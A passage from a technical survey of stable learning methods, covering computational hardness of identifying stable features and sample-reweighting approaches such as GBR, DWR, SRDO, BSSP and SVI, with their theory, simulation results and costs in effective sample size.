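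This result rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. Gu and colleagues also cover the case where the data identify the stable set. A fast algorithm for that case would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem with quickly checkable solutions, so ruling one out requires the slightly stronger assumption that some of these problems have no fast randomised algorithm either.

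Both assumptions were still open in late November 2026. That month, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that P versus NP remained unresolved. Three days later, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) still treated a solution as hypothetical.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, that 3SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved it, as Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports. The theorems by Gu and colleagues don't use this hypothesis, so they still hold. But the hypothesis can no longer support the stronger claim that searching for stable features must take close to exponential time, and methods with running times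 between fast and exponential remain possible.

Zhou and colleagues prove a different kind of hardness result, for finding the stable direction from a limited number of samples. They construct data in which exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples, but any fast algorithm that came close to the right answer would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, in which the goal is to find the few features, among many, whose combination predicts $Y$. They assume without proof that this problem is hard on average.

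The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small, and it seems nobody had publicly refuted this by late 2026. But Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows directly from existing results about planted cliques. The assumption is also not known to follow from P ≠ NP, which concerns the hardest cases rather than average ones.

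The barrier is also less relevant to noisy features than it may appear. In the construction, only one extra feature's relation to $Y$ changes, and comparing covariances between environments identifies it immediately. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the remaining features, which would be just as hard with one environment. In separate simulations with many misleading features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. This gap is more relevant to the computational difficulty of finding stable features, although it doesn't prove that a better fast method is impossible.

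The failures of IRM and REx described earlier do not depend on any of these assumptions, because they come from the objectives themselves and more computation would not fix them. FAIR's guarantees, by contrast, apply to the best solution of its objective, and Gu and colleagues note that gradient descent works well in practice but is not guaranteed to find that solution.

Identifying the stable features is computationally hard in the worst case, but fast methods can work on easier data. Zhou and colleagues list several such cases. In one, the stable and noisy features are uncorrelated within each environment, so testing features one at a time is enough. Gu and colleagues propose a regression that penalises each coefficient according to how much predictions can vary between environments when the model includes that feature. One setting controls how much computation goes into estimating this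 variation, and a small amount is enough if the relations among the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure. A second setting controls the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and as the penalty grows, the coefficients move continuously towards those of the stable model.

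## How does stable learning reweight a single training environment?

All the methods in the last section need data from at least two environments, but often only one is available, such as a single hospital's records. Stable learning is a family of methods for this case. It assumes that $P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S)$, so a noisy feature in $V$ can correlate with the response $Y$ only through its correlation with the stable features $S$. The methods look for sample weights that make the features independent of one another, which doesn't require knowing which features are noisy, and then fit an ordinary model to the weighted data.

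### Every feature as a treatment

The idea of reweighting the data comes from causal inference. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to older patients. Comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. A balancing method weights the patients so that the two groups have the same averages for age and every other recorded characteristic. The difference between the weighted recovery rates then estimates the drug's effect, as long as no unrecorded characteristic influences both treatment and recovery.

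Such methods usually study one treatment, which the researcher picks beforehand. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues instead took each feature in turn as the treatment, and looked for a single set of weights that balances the remaining features every time. For features that are 0 or 1, and a weight $W_i$ for sample $i$, the weights minimise the global balancing loss

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big\| m_j(1) - m_j(0) \big\|_2^2, \qquad m_j(t) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,X_{ij}=t} W_i\,X_{i,-j}}{\sum_{i:\,X_{ij}=t} W_i}.$$

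Here $p$ is the number of features, and $X_{i,-j}$ contains all of sample $i$'s features except feature $j$. The term $m_j(1)$ is the weighted average of the other features among samples that have feature $j$, and $m_j(0)$ is the same average among samples that lack it.

In the country album, grass is behind 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other subjects. For simplicity, let $S$ be 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. With equal weights, $S=1$ in 90% of the grassy pictures and 10% of the rest. The difference is 0.8, which is squared in the loss, so grass and $S$ each contribute 0.64 when used as the treatment. If the rare pictures (dogs without grass and other subjects with it) get nine times the weight of the others, $S$ is 1 in half of the grassy pictures and half of the rest, by weight, and the loss is zero. Grass then no longer predicts dogs in the weighted album, but ears and noses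 still do.

Global balancing regression (GBR) combines this loss with logistic regression. It minimises the weighted prediction loss while keeping the balancing loss, the coefficients and the sum of squared weights below set limits. The limit on squared weights prevents a few samples from dominating.

### The ideal weights

If every combination of feature values has positive probability, some set of weights brings the balancing loss to zero as the data grow. Kuang and colleagues give one explicitly:

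$$W_i = \frac{1}{P(X = x_i)}.$$

These weights give each of the $2^p$ combinations of $p$ binary features the same total weight. In the weighted distribution $\tilde P$, every combination therefore has probability $1/2^p$. This equals the product of the features' marginal probabilities, which are each $1/2$, so all the features are independent.

The proof that $V$ and $Y$ are then independent takes one line. The weights depend only on the features, so they leave $P(y \mid x)$ alone, and by assumption this equals $P(y \mid s)$. Therefore

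$$\tilde P(y \mid v) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\,\tilde P(s \mid v) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\,\tilde P(s) = \tilde P(y).$$

The middle step uses the independence of $S$ and $V$. The right-hand side doesn't contain $v$, so the noisy features carry no information about the response.

Reweighting helps even when the model can't express $P(y \mid s)$. As shown earlier, a noisy feature gets a nonzero coefficient when it can substitute for a term that the model lacks. In the ideally weighted data, $V$ is independent of $S$ and of every function of $S$, so it cannot substitute for a missing term. With unlimited data, least squares or logistic regression with an intercept gives $V$ a coefficient of zero, however badly the model fits $P(y \mid s)$.

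The proof fails if $P(Y \mid S, V)$ depends on $V$. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for features of any type, weights depending only on $X$ leave $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. Such weights can therefore imitate covariate shift but not conditional shift. In the first training environment of the two-bit example, $S$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time and $V$ agrees 90%. Weighting by $1/P(X = x)$ makes $S$ and $V$ independent, but $V$ still agrees with $Y$ in 86% of the weighted data and $S$ in only 61%, so a model trained on the weighted data would still follow $V$.

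### Compressing the features first

The ideal weights are rarely available. Twenty binary features have more than a million combinations, so a few thousand samples miss nearly all of them. Kuang and colleagues work out how much imbalance can remain when the observed combinations all get the same total weight. The largest difference between two of the averages in the loss can be 0.5 if a quarter of the possible combinations are missing, and 1 if half are. It reaches 1, for instance, when two features always agree, because no weights can then separate them.

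Deep global balancing regression (DGBR) therefore compresses the features with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to turn its input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from that list. Let $\phi$ be the compression. DGBR still uses every original feature as a treatment, but it balances $\phi(X_{i,-j})$ instead of $X_{i,-j}$, and predicts $Y$ from $\phi(X_i)$. It trains the autoencoder, the sample weights and the prediction model together, updating each in turn while holding the other two fixed.

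Compressing the features leaves fewer of them to balance and lets the model use nonlinear relations among them. Kuang and colleagues justify the compression by citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which some mapping into a much smaller space nearly preserves the distances between samples. But it doesn't follow that balancing the compressed features also balances the original ones, so the proof above doesn't automatically carry over to DGBR.

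Kuang and colleagues compared four methods on simulated data with 20 to 80 features and 1,000 to 4,000 samples: logistic regression, logistic regression with an autoencoder, GBR and DGBR. Balancing made the predictions more stable both with and without the autoencoder, and DGBR had the lowest errors. In one set of simulations, the sample selection tied $V$ to a function of $S$, as the theory requires. In another, it tied $V$ directly to $Y$, which violates the assumption, but balancing still helped. Their explanation is that $S$ largely determines $Y$ in these data. If $S$ determined $Y$ completely, selecting on $Y$ would be a way of selecting on $S$, and the assumption would hold.

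As the strength of balancing increased, both the average error and the stability error fell at first. Past a certain point, the stability error kept falling but the average error slowly rose, because the method was giving up accuracy for balance.

This strength is hard to choose with a single environment, because a random validation set would favour models that use the noisy features. Kuang and colleagues create artificial environments by resampling the training data with bias, changing the distribution of the features that had little estimated effect after balancing. The tuning therefore depends on whether an initial run of the method correctly identified the noisy features.

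### Advertising on WeChat

The main real-data test of DGBR used an advertisement for Longchamp handbags on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, where 14,891 users clicked "Like" and 93,108 clicked "Dislike". The features included gender, number of friends, type of phone and account settings, all converted to 0 or 1. To make overlap more plausible, Kuang and colleagues kept only features that were 1 for 20% to 80% of users.

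"Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments" tests DGBR in artificially created environments. It takes features with no apparent relation to the response, selects samples so that four of them correlate with the response, and makes that correlation differ between training and testing. DGBR gave the most stable predictions, much as it did in the simulations.

In a more natural test, every method was trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups: twenties, thirties, forties, and 50 or over. DGBR did about as well as the other methods on users in their twenties and better on the three older groups. However, its error varied more between groups than the other methods' errors did, even though it was designed to reduce that variation.

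Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences in $P(Y)$, the share of users who liked the advertisement. When they resampled the groups so that each had the overall share of 13.8%, DGBR had the lowest average error and the lowest stability error. This makes their explanation plausible, but someone using the model couldn't make the same correction, because it requires knowing the responses in the new environment. Selecting records by their response also generally changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so the resampled groups differ from the originals in more than $P(Y)$. The test is stronger evidence that DGBR is accurate on unfamiliar age groups than that it is stable across them.

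### Decorrelated weighting regression

GBR and DGBR require binary features and a binary response. In their 2020 paper on misspecified models, Kuang and colleagues extended the approach to continuous data with decorrelated weighting regression (DWR). Two variables $X_j$ and $X_k$ that take finitely many values are independent if

$$E[X_j^a X_k^b] = E[X_j^a]\,E[X_k^b]$$

for all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Enforcing all these conditions is impractical, so DWR uses only $a = b = 1$. Its loss is the sum of squared weighted covariances between the features:

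$$\mathcal{L}_B = \sum_{j}\sum_{k \ne j}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i X_{ij}X_{ik} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i X_{ij}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i X_{ik}\Big)^2 .$$

The full method minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i W_i (Y_i - X_i\beta)^2$, subject to limits on $\mathcal{L}_B$, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and the average squared weight. The weights cannot be negative, and their average must stay close to 1.

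1. Set every weight to 1 and every coefficient to 0.
2. Adjust the weights by gradient descent with the coefficients fixed.
3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent with the weights fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops changing.

Each round takes time proportional to $np^2$. Many sets of weights can make $\mathcal{L}_B$ zero, but Kuang and colleagues prove that penalising the squared weights makes the solution unique under certain conditions on $n$, $p$ and the penalties.

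As a side effect, step 2 tends to reduce the weights of samples with large errors, because this lowers the objective. The weights then depend on $Y$ as well as on $X$, so weighting is no longer strictly guaranteed to leave $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. Learning the weights from the features alone and fitting the regression afterwards avoids the problem.

A more basic limitation is that features can be uncorrelated without being independent. In the omitted-term example, where $Y = S^2$ and $V = S^2 - 1$ plus noise in the training environment, $S$ and $V$ have no linear correlation. Equal weights already make $\mathcal{L}_B$ zero, so decorrelation leaves the slope on $V$ at 2/3. Adding conditions with $a = 2$ to the loss would detect the dependence. Kuang and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments use only first moments.

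The experiments use the simulations described earlier, where a linear model omits the product of three stable features. Half of the features are stable, and sample selection correlates a tenth of all the features with the response. A bias rate $r$ sets the strength of the correlation, and a negative $r$ reverses it. The models are trained at one value of $r$ and tested at values from $-3$ to 3. Each cell below gives the result for least squares, then for DWR, with 2,000 training samples. The coefficient column gives the total absolute weight on the noisy features.

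| Features | Training bias rate | Noisy coefficients | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.441, 0.119 | 0.568, 0.476 | 0.144, 0.008 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.243, 0.052 | 0.486, 0.476 | 0.058, 0.010 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.426, 0.260 | 0.523, 0.480 | 0.116, 0.014 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.661, 0.606 | 0.532, 0.490 | 0.138, 0.073 |

With ten features and a bias rate of 2.0, DWR cut the stability error by 94% and the average error by 16%. Ridge regression and the lasso both did slightly worse than least squares. DWR's average error was the same at both bias rates, as expected of a model that makes little use of the biased feature.

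DWR improved stability less with 40 features than with ten. At a bias rate of 1.5, it cut the stability error by 83% with ten features but by only 47% with 40. It cut the total weight on noisy features by 79% with ten features and by just 8% with 40. The average error, however, fell more with 40 features (8%) than with ten (2%). Stability probably improved less partly because DWR had to decorrelate 780 pairs of features instead of 45 with the same number of samples. The number of biased features also rose from one to four.

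These averages also depend on the choice of test environments. For models trained at a bias rate of 1.7, DWR did worse than least squares when the test rate was above 1.3, because $V$ was still a good substitute for the missing product. DWR did much better when the test rate was below $-1.3$ and the correlation had reversed. Without reversals among the test environments, its average benefit would have been smaller, or even a loss. DWR also doesn't add the missing term, so an analyst who knew to include the product of the three features would do better than DWR.

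Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in air pollution data from ten American states. The response was the concentration of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), and the features were temperature, humidity, pressure, and wind speed and direction. They trained every model on data from one state. DWR had larger errors than the other methods in states whose average weather resembled the training state's, and smaller errors in the states that differed most. Its predictions were the most stable across all ten states.

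However, Kuang and colleagues tuned the methods on labelled data from the training state and three others, and all four were also among the ten test states. This was therefore not purely a test of learning from one environment. Someone with data from a single state would have less information for choosing how strongly to decorrelate.

### Estimating a density ratio

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) approaches the problem through collinearity, meaning strong linear relations among the features. It assumes that $Y$ is linear in $X$ apart from noise and a misspecification term $b(x)$ whose absolute value is at most $\delta$. With unlimited data, the error in the fitted slopes can be as large as $\delta/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, this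 eigenvalue is $1 - |\rho|$. The bound is $\delta$ at zero correlation, about $3.2\delta$ at 0.9 and $10\delta$ at 0.99, so a small misspecification can cause large errors when features are strongly correlated.

Their method, the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), aims for a distribution in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. The weight that achieves this is the product of the separate densities divided by the joint density:

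$$w(x) = \frac{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_p)}{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_p)}.$$

Estimating these densities directly is hard with many features, so SRDO trains a classifier instead.

1. Build an artificial dataset by drawing each feature separately at random from its column in the real data. This breaks all the links between features.
2. Train a classifier to tell artificial samples from real ones.
3. Give each real sample the weight $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the classifier's probability that the sample is artificial, and rescale the weights to average 1.
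4. Fit the regression to the real data with these weights.

In the country album, pictures of dogs without grass are rare among the real pictures but common among the artificial ones, so they get large weights. The weights are exactly the same as before, because half the pictures show dogs and half have grass.

With a flexible classifier, SRDO can detect any kind of dependence, whereas DWR's loss measures only linear correlation. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, SRDO would make $S$ and $V$ independent in the omitted-term example. The slope on $V$ would then be zero, and the model would always predict 1. Its squared error would be 2 in both environments, compared with 0.67 and 6 for ordinary least squares. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) notes that in practice SRDO creates its artificial data by rough resampling, which makes the estimated ratio inaccurate.

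Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on simulated data with ten features in correlated groups, training at one correlation and testing at others. The table gives the average error, with its standard deviation over the test environments in brackets.

| Training correlation | Samples | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
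| 0.9 | 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

SRDO helped most when the correlation was strong and the dataset was large. With 500 samples, it did not reduce the average error, and it estimated the coefficients less accurately than least squares did. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance that weighting introduces.

These gains are hard to interpret because the extra term in the simulation is linear in the features. The paper defines this term as $Xv$, where $v$ is the direction in which the features vary least, so a linear model can express it. With unlimited data, any positive weights that depend only on the features would give the same coefficients as least squares. The theory of misspecification therefore doesn't explain why SRDO did better here. The DWR simulations test that theory more directly because they omit a product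 of features.

Two tests on real data do not have this problem. The first trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1919 to predict house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 features. SRDO was about as accurate as the other methods for that period and the next, and more accurate for the four later periods. The second test used WeChat advertising data with 56 features and trained models on users in their twenties. SRDO generally helped when the age groups differed a lot, but the improvement was moderate, which Shen and colleagues attributed to weaker collinearity.

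*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DWR and SRDO on simulated data in which a linear model again omits the product of three stable features. The table shows the average error, with the stability error in brackets. The bias rate was 2.1 except in the last row, where it was 2.5.

| Correlated features | Samples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
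| Stable only (0.9) | 1,000 | 0.393 (0.057) | 0.600 (0.054) | 0.405 (0.034) |
| Stable only (0.9) | 15,000 | 0.382 (0.045) | 0.391 (0.038) | 0.428 (0.030) |
| Stable and noisy (0.7) | 1,000 | 0.532 (0.158) | 0.519 (0.055) | 0.460 (0.072) |
| Stable and noisy (0.7) | 1,000 | 0.602 (0.218) | 0.861 (0.146) | 0.488 (0.089) |

Both methods had a lower stability error than least squares in every row, but often a higher average error. In the first row, DWR's average error was 53% higher than that of least squares, while its stability error was barely lower. Both methods decorrelate the stable features from one another as well as from the noisy ones. Decorrelating the stable features from one another isn't needed for stability, and it greatly reduces the effective sample size when they are strongly correlated.

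As a remedy, Yu and colleagues learn ten sets of weights from different random starting points and average them. This lowered DWR's average error in the first row from 0.600 to 0.507, still worse than least squares. With 15,000 samples, it lowered the error from 0.391 to 0.375, slightly better than least squares.

### Choosing a subset by a factorial design

The global balancing loss compares features two at a time, so it can miss dependence among three or more. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent coin flips, coded 1 and $-1$, and let $V$ agree with their product 90% of the time. Every pair of these features is independent, so equal weights already make the loss zero. If $Y = S_1S_2$, a linear model still gives $V$ a slope of 0.8.

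*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*, by Kuang and colleagues, generalises the loss to handle such cases. For each feature, the new loss takes every product of $k$ other features, coded 0 and 1, and compares its average in the samples that have the feature with its average in those that lack it. The original loss is the case $k = 1$. In the coin-flip example, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both 1 in 45% of the samples with $V=1$ and in 5% of the others, so the loss for $k=2$ detects the dependence.

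Instead of learning weights, their method (BSSP) picks a small subset of the samples in which the features are already balanced. The template for this subset is a fractional factorial design, a tool that statisticians use to plan experiments without running every combination of settings. With three features, for example, an experimenter might run only four of the eight combinations:

| $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $V$ |
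|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain each pair of values exactly once, so each feature is balanced against each of the others. But the third column is the product of the first two, so this design cannot separate the effect of $V$ from the interaction of $S_1$ and $S_2$. The design has resolution 3, where resolution measures how well a design separates effects. In a design of resolution $R$, any $R-1$ columns contain every combination of values equally often.

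Kuang and colleagues prove that an equally weighted subset matching such a design has zero loss for every $k$ up to $R-2$. Each feature is present in half of the chosen samples, so every difference in the loss is proportional to the sum over those samples of a product of $k$ features and feature $j$, with feature $j$ coded as 1 or $-1$. Recoding the other features in the same way turns this into a sum of products of at most $k+1$ columns. Since $k+1 \le R-1$, each product is 1 as often as it is $-1$, so every difference is zero.

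The experiments use ten features and a template of 128 rows with resolution 5, an eighth of the 1,024 possible combinations. This template removes dependence between any feature and the products of up to three others. For each row, the algorithm looks for a training sample with the same feature values. If some rows have no match, it reorders the template's columns and tries again. If no order gives a complete match, it keeps the subset closest to balance. Low-order dependence counts more heavily in this choice because low-order effects are more likely to matter.

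In a simulation with 2,000 samples, $Y$ depended partly on the product of two stable features, and the linear model omitted this product. GBR's weights removed the correlation between the biased noisy feature and the stable features, but the noisy feature still correlated with the omitted product and with $Y$. BSSP removed those correlations too, and its predictions were more stable even though it used at most 128 samples.

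Kuang and colleagues also tested BSSP on the WeChat data and on voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, which they used to predict the severity of each patient's symptoms. They trained the models on 21 of these patients and tested them on three groups of seven others. On both datasets, BSSP predicted about as well as ordinary regression in the training environment and better than both ordinary regression and GBR in the new ones. The paper does not compare BSSP with DWR or SRDO. BSSP requires every feature to be binary, so measurements such as age had to be split at their averages, which lost the detail within each half.

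### Reweighting by the prediction

The 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues also starts from a single environment, but it uses weights to test a prediction function instead of separating the features. It assumes that $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal prediction function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The average squared error of $g_0$ is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. Weights that depend only on the prediction therefore create synthetic environments in which $g_0$ has the same average squared error.

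For every threshold $t$, the method compares the average squared error of the samples with predictions up to $t$ with the overall average. These comparisons are enough, so it doesn't need to check every possible weighting. It adds a penalty for the differences to the ordinary squared error. Unlike stable learning, the method allows some features to be effects of $Y$, which makes $P(Y \mid X)$ unstable when the mechanisms behind those features change.

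Equal errors do not identify the causal function by themselves. If all the variables are jointly normal, least-squares residuals are independent of the predictions, so ordinary regression on causes and effects of $Y$ together passes the test with a lower error than the causal function. Yang and colleagues therefore need a further orthogonality condition to prove that their method finds $g_0$. In simulations that met their structural assumptions, the method recovered $g_0$ and remained accurate after interventions on variables downstream of $Y$. On real data from gene experiments, a version combined with a method for several environments had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, but this result does not measure how well the method works with only one environment.

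## When does reweighting towards independent features work, and what does it cost?

For binary features, ideal weights make the noisy features independent of the response. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to features of any type and identified which features a weighted regression then selects. Its main theorems assume ideal weights and unlimited data. With real data, nearly ideal weights can leave most of the sample with little influence on the regression.

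### The minimal stable variable set

Xu and colleagues call a set of features $S$ a stable variable set if

$$E(Y \mid S) = E(Y \mid X),$$

so that the other features don't improve the average prediction. The minimal stable variable set is a stable set from which nothing more can go. It can leave out features that affect only the scatter of $Y$ around its average.

There is only one minimal stable set if the data have overlap, meaning that every combination of feature values has positive probability. Suppose that $\{S, A\}$ and $\{S, B\}$ are both stable. Then $E(Y \mid S, A) = E(Y \mid S, B)$. The left side doesn't vary with $B$ and the right side doesn't vary with $A$, so if all combinations of $A$ and $B$ occur, both sides can depend only on $S$. Without overlap, there can be more than one minimal stable set. If every dog in an album is on grass and nothing else is, the dog's shape and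 the grass are each a minimal stable set, and we can't tell from the album which one to use.

The best prediction under squared error is $E(Y \mid X)$, and covariate shift does not change that function. The minimal set is optimal under covariate shift because it is the smallest set that lets a flexible enough model match the best possible predictor in any new environment with the same range of feature values. A model with all the features could do equally well if it learned $E(Y \mid X)$ exactly, but real models rarely do. In a simulation with five stable and five noisy features, a small neural network had its lowest error in new environments when it used exactly the five stable ones.

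The result also holds for log loss with two classes. It doesn't cover absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median, and may not apply to problems with more than two classes.

### Why weighted least squares finds it

Take any positive weights $w(X)$ that make the features independent, with mean zero. The weighted covariance matrix is then diagonal, so each slope depends on one feature alone:

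$$\beta_w(X_i) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}_w(X_i)}.$$

If $X_i$ is outside the minimal set, $E(Y \mid X)$ is a function $f$ of the other features. Then $\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i, f)$, which is zero because the weights make $X_i$ independent of those features. As with binary features, $f$ doesn't have to be linear.

The converse is weaker, because Xu and colleagues prove only that some independence weights give each feature in the minimal set a nonzero slope. In the omitted-term example, where $Y = S^2$ and $S$ is standard normal, weights that keep the distribution of $S$ give $S$ a slope of zero, so the regression discards the stable feature along with the noisy one. Weights that skew the distribution would give $S$ a nonzero slope. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare, but they could arise whenever both extremes of a feature raise a risk by similar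 amounts.

With limited data, the bound on the squared error in the coefficients has two main terms. The first shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples and grows with the largest weight. The second depends on $\epsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between the estimated and ideal weights, so more samples reduce it only if they also improve the estimated weights.

In simulations with 10,000 samples, DWR, which removes linear correlations between features, and SRDO, which removes all dependence between them, picked out the stable features better than the lasso, random forests and six other selection methods. DWR did worse than SRDO when the response was a complicated function of the stable features and the selection bias was strong. Every method kept its top five features, which was the right number, but an analyst with real data wouldn't know how many to keep.

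### When the response follows the noisy feature

The theorems assume covariate shift, which rules out the two-bit example. With all variables coded 0 and 1, Bayes' rule gives these averages for the first training environment and the test environment:

$$E(Y \mid S, V) = 0.04 + 0.21S + 0.71V \quad\text{in training},$$

$$E(Y \mid S, V) = 0.75 + 0.21S - 0.71V \quad\text{in the test environment}.$$

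Both equations are linear, apart from rounding, so a linear model is correct in training. With unlimited data, any positive weights that depend only on $S$ and $V$ therefore give the same coefficients. Reweighting to make the features independent does not change this model, which still gives $V$ a slope of 0.71 when it should be $-0.71$.

The regression result agrees with the theorems, because the minimal stable variable set in the training environment is $\{S, V\}$. Only weights that depend on $Y$ as well as the features could change the relation between the features and $Y$, and choosing such weights usually requires knowing or guessing something about $V$.

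### Weights with infinite variance

The omitted-term example does satisfy the assumption of covariate shift. DWR leaves $V$ its slope there, while full independence would remove it. SRDO's exact weights, which keep each feature's own distribution, simplify to

$$w(s, v) = \frac{p(v)}{p(v \mid s)}.$$

Their average is 1, but their average square is

$$E(w^2) = \int p(v)^2 \left(\int \frac{p(s)}{p(v \mid s)}\,ds\right) dv.$$

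Given $s$, $V$ is normal with mean $s^2 - 1$ and variance 1, so $1/p(v \mid s)$ grows roughly like $e^{s^4/2}$. The density $p(s)$ falls like $e^{-s^2/2}$, too slowly to offset this growth. The inner integral is infinite for every $v$, so the weights have infinite variance.

In the training data, $V$ is close to 8 when $S = 3$. Independence requires $V$ to be near 0 about as often at $S = 3$ as at other values of $S$. A record with $S = 3$ and $V = 0$ would need a weight of over 50 trillion, and no real dataset would contain such a record. The finite-sample bound doesn't help either, because bounded estimates of these weights have an infinite $\epsilon^2$.

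Independence alone doesn't make the variance infinite here. The theorems hold for any target distribution in which the features are independent. One with much thinner tails would give weights with finite variance, but records far from the centre would then count for very little.

### The cost in samples

The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

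The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all the weights are the same. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, explains that the variance of a weighted average is inversely proportional to $n_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $n$.

Suppose that two binary features are each 1 half the time and agree with probability $a$. Independence weights are $1/(2a)$ for records where they agree and $1/(2(1-a))$ for the others. Their mean square is $1/(4a(1-a))$, so

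$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = 4a(1-a) = 1 - \rho^2,$$

where $\rho = 2a - 1$ is the correlation. At 90% agreement, as in the country album, 1,000 pictures are worth 360. At 99% they are worth about 40, and at 100% there is no overlap and no such weights exist.

For two normal features with correlation $\rho$, a similar calculation gives an effective share of the sample of $\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}/(1 - \rho^2)$ if $\rho$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Outside that range, the weights have infinite variance and this share tends to zero as the data grow.

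| Correlation | Two balanced binary features | Two normal features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 (90% agreement) | 36% | 0% |
| 0.98 (99% agreement) | 4% | 0% |

The losses in effective sample size multiply across separate pairs of correlated features. With five pairs of binary features, each with 90% agreement, reweighting leaves an effective sample size of $0.36^5$, or 0.6% of the original, whether the pairs are stable or noisy.

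A common remedy for large weights is to clip them at some maximum. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies this by showing that the mean square of the weights controls both the variance of the weighted loss and the effective sample size. Xu and colleagues clipped SRDO's weights at 5, 10 or 20. If two binary features agree 99% of the time, the records where they disagree need a weight of 50 to make the features independent. Clipping that weight at 20 raises the effective sample size from 4% to 12%, but the features still agree in 71% of the weighted data, compared with 50% if they were independent.

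### Removing only the correlations that matter

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* proposes a method, SVI, that avoids decorrelating the stable features from one another. It relies on a sparse model, which uses few features, to discard noisy features that are still weakly correlated with the stable ones. The supporting theorem concerns the lasso. As the sample grows, the lasso selects exactly the stable features with probability approaching 1 if, for every noisy feature,

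$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(V, S)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\big| < 1$$

by some fixed margin. In the earlier example where $Y = S_1 + S_2$ and $V$ is the same sum plus a little noise, $V$ has a correlation of 0.69 with each stable feature. With all the features scaled to variance 1, the left side is 1.38, so the condition fails, and the lasso does give weight to $V$. Reweighting would only have to bring the two correlations below 0.5 to satisfy the condition.

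The theorem also assumes that any term missing from the linear model is uncorrelated with the linear part. The missing term must be uncorrelated with $V$ as well. If $Y = S + S^2$ in the omitted-term example, $V$ is uncorrelated with $S$ and the left side is zero, yet a lasso with a small penalty still gives $V$ a slope of nearly 2/3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover noisy features that substitute directly for a missing term.

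SVI alternates between two steps.

1. Learn weights that reduce the covariances between features, multiplying each covariance by $1 - \mu_i\mu_j$. Here $\mu_i$ is the current estimate of the probability that feature $i$ is stable, and it starts at 0.
2. Fit a sparse model to the weighted data and update the $\mu_i$.

If two features both look stable, $1 - \mu_i\mu_j$ is close to zero, so the next set of weights leaves their correlation in place. At the end, SVI keeps the features with high $\mu_i$ and trains a new model on them.

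The paper tested SVI on simulated data in which the stable features had a correlation of 0.9 and the linear model omitted a product of three of them. The table shows the average error, with the stability error in brackets.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 (0.084) | 0.428 (0.084) |
| DWR | 0.586 (0.043) | 0.421 (0.027) |
| SRDO | 0.601 (0.040) | 0.433 (0.035) |
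| SVI, one round | 0.374 (0.023) | 0.380 (0.038) |
| SVI | 0.356 (0.020) | 0.357 (0.013) |

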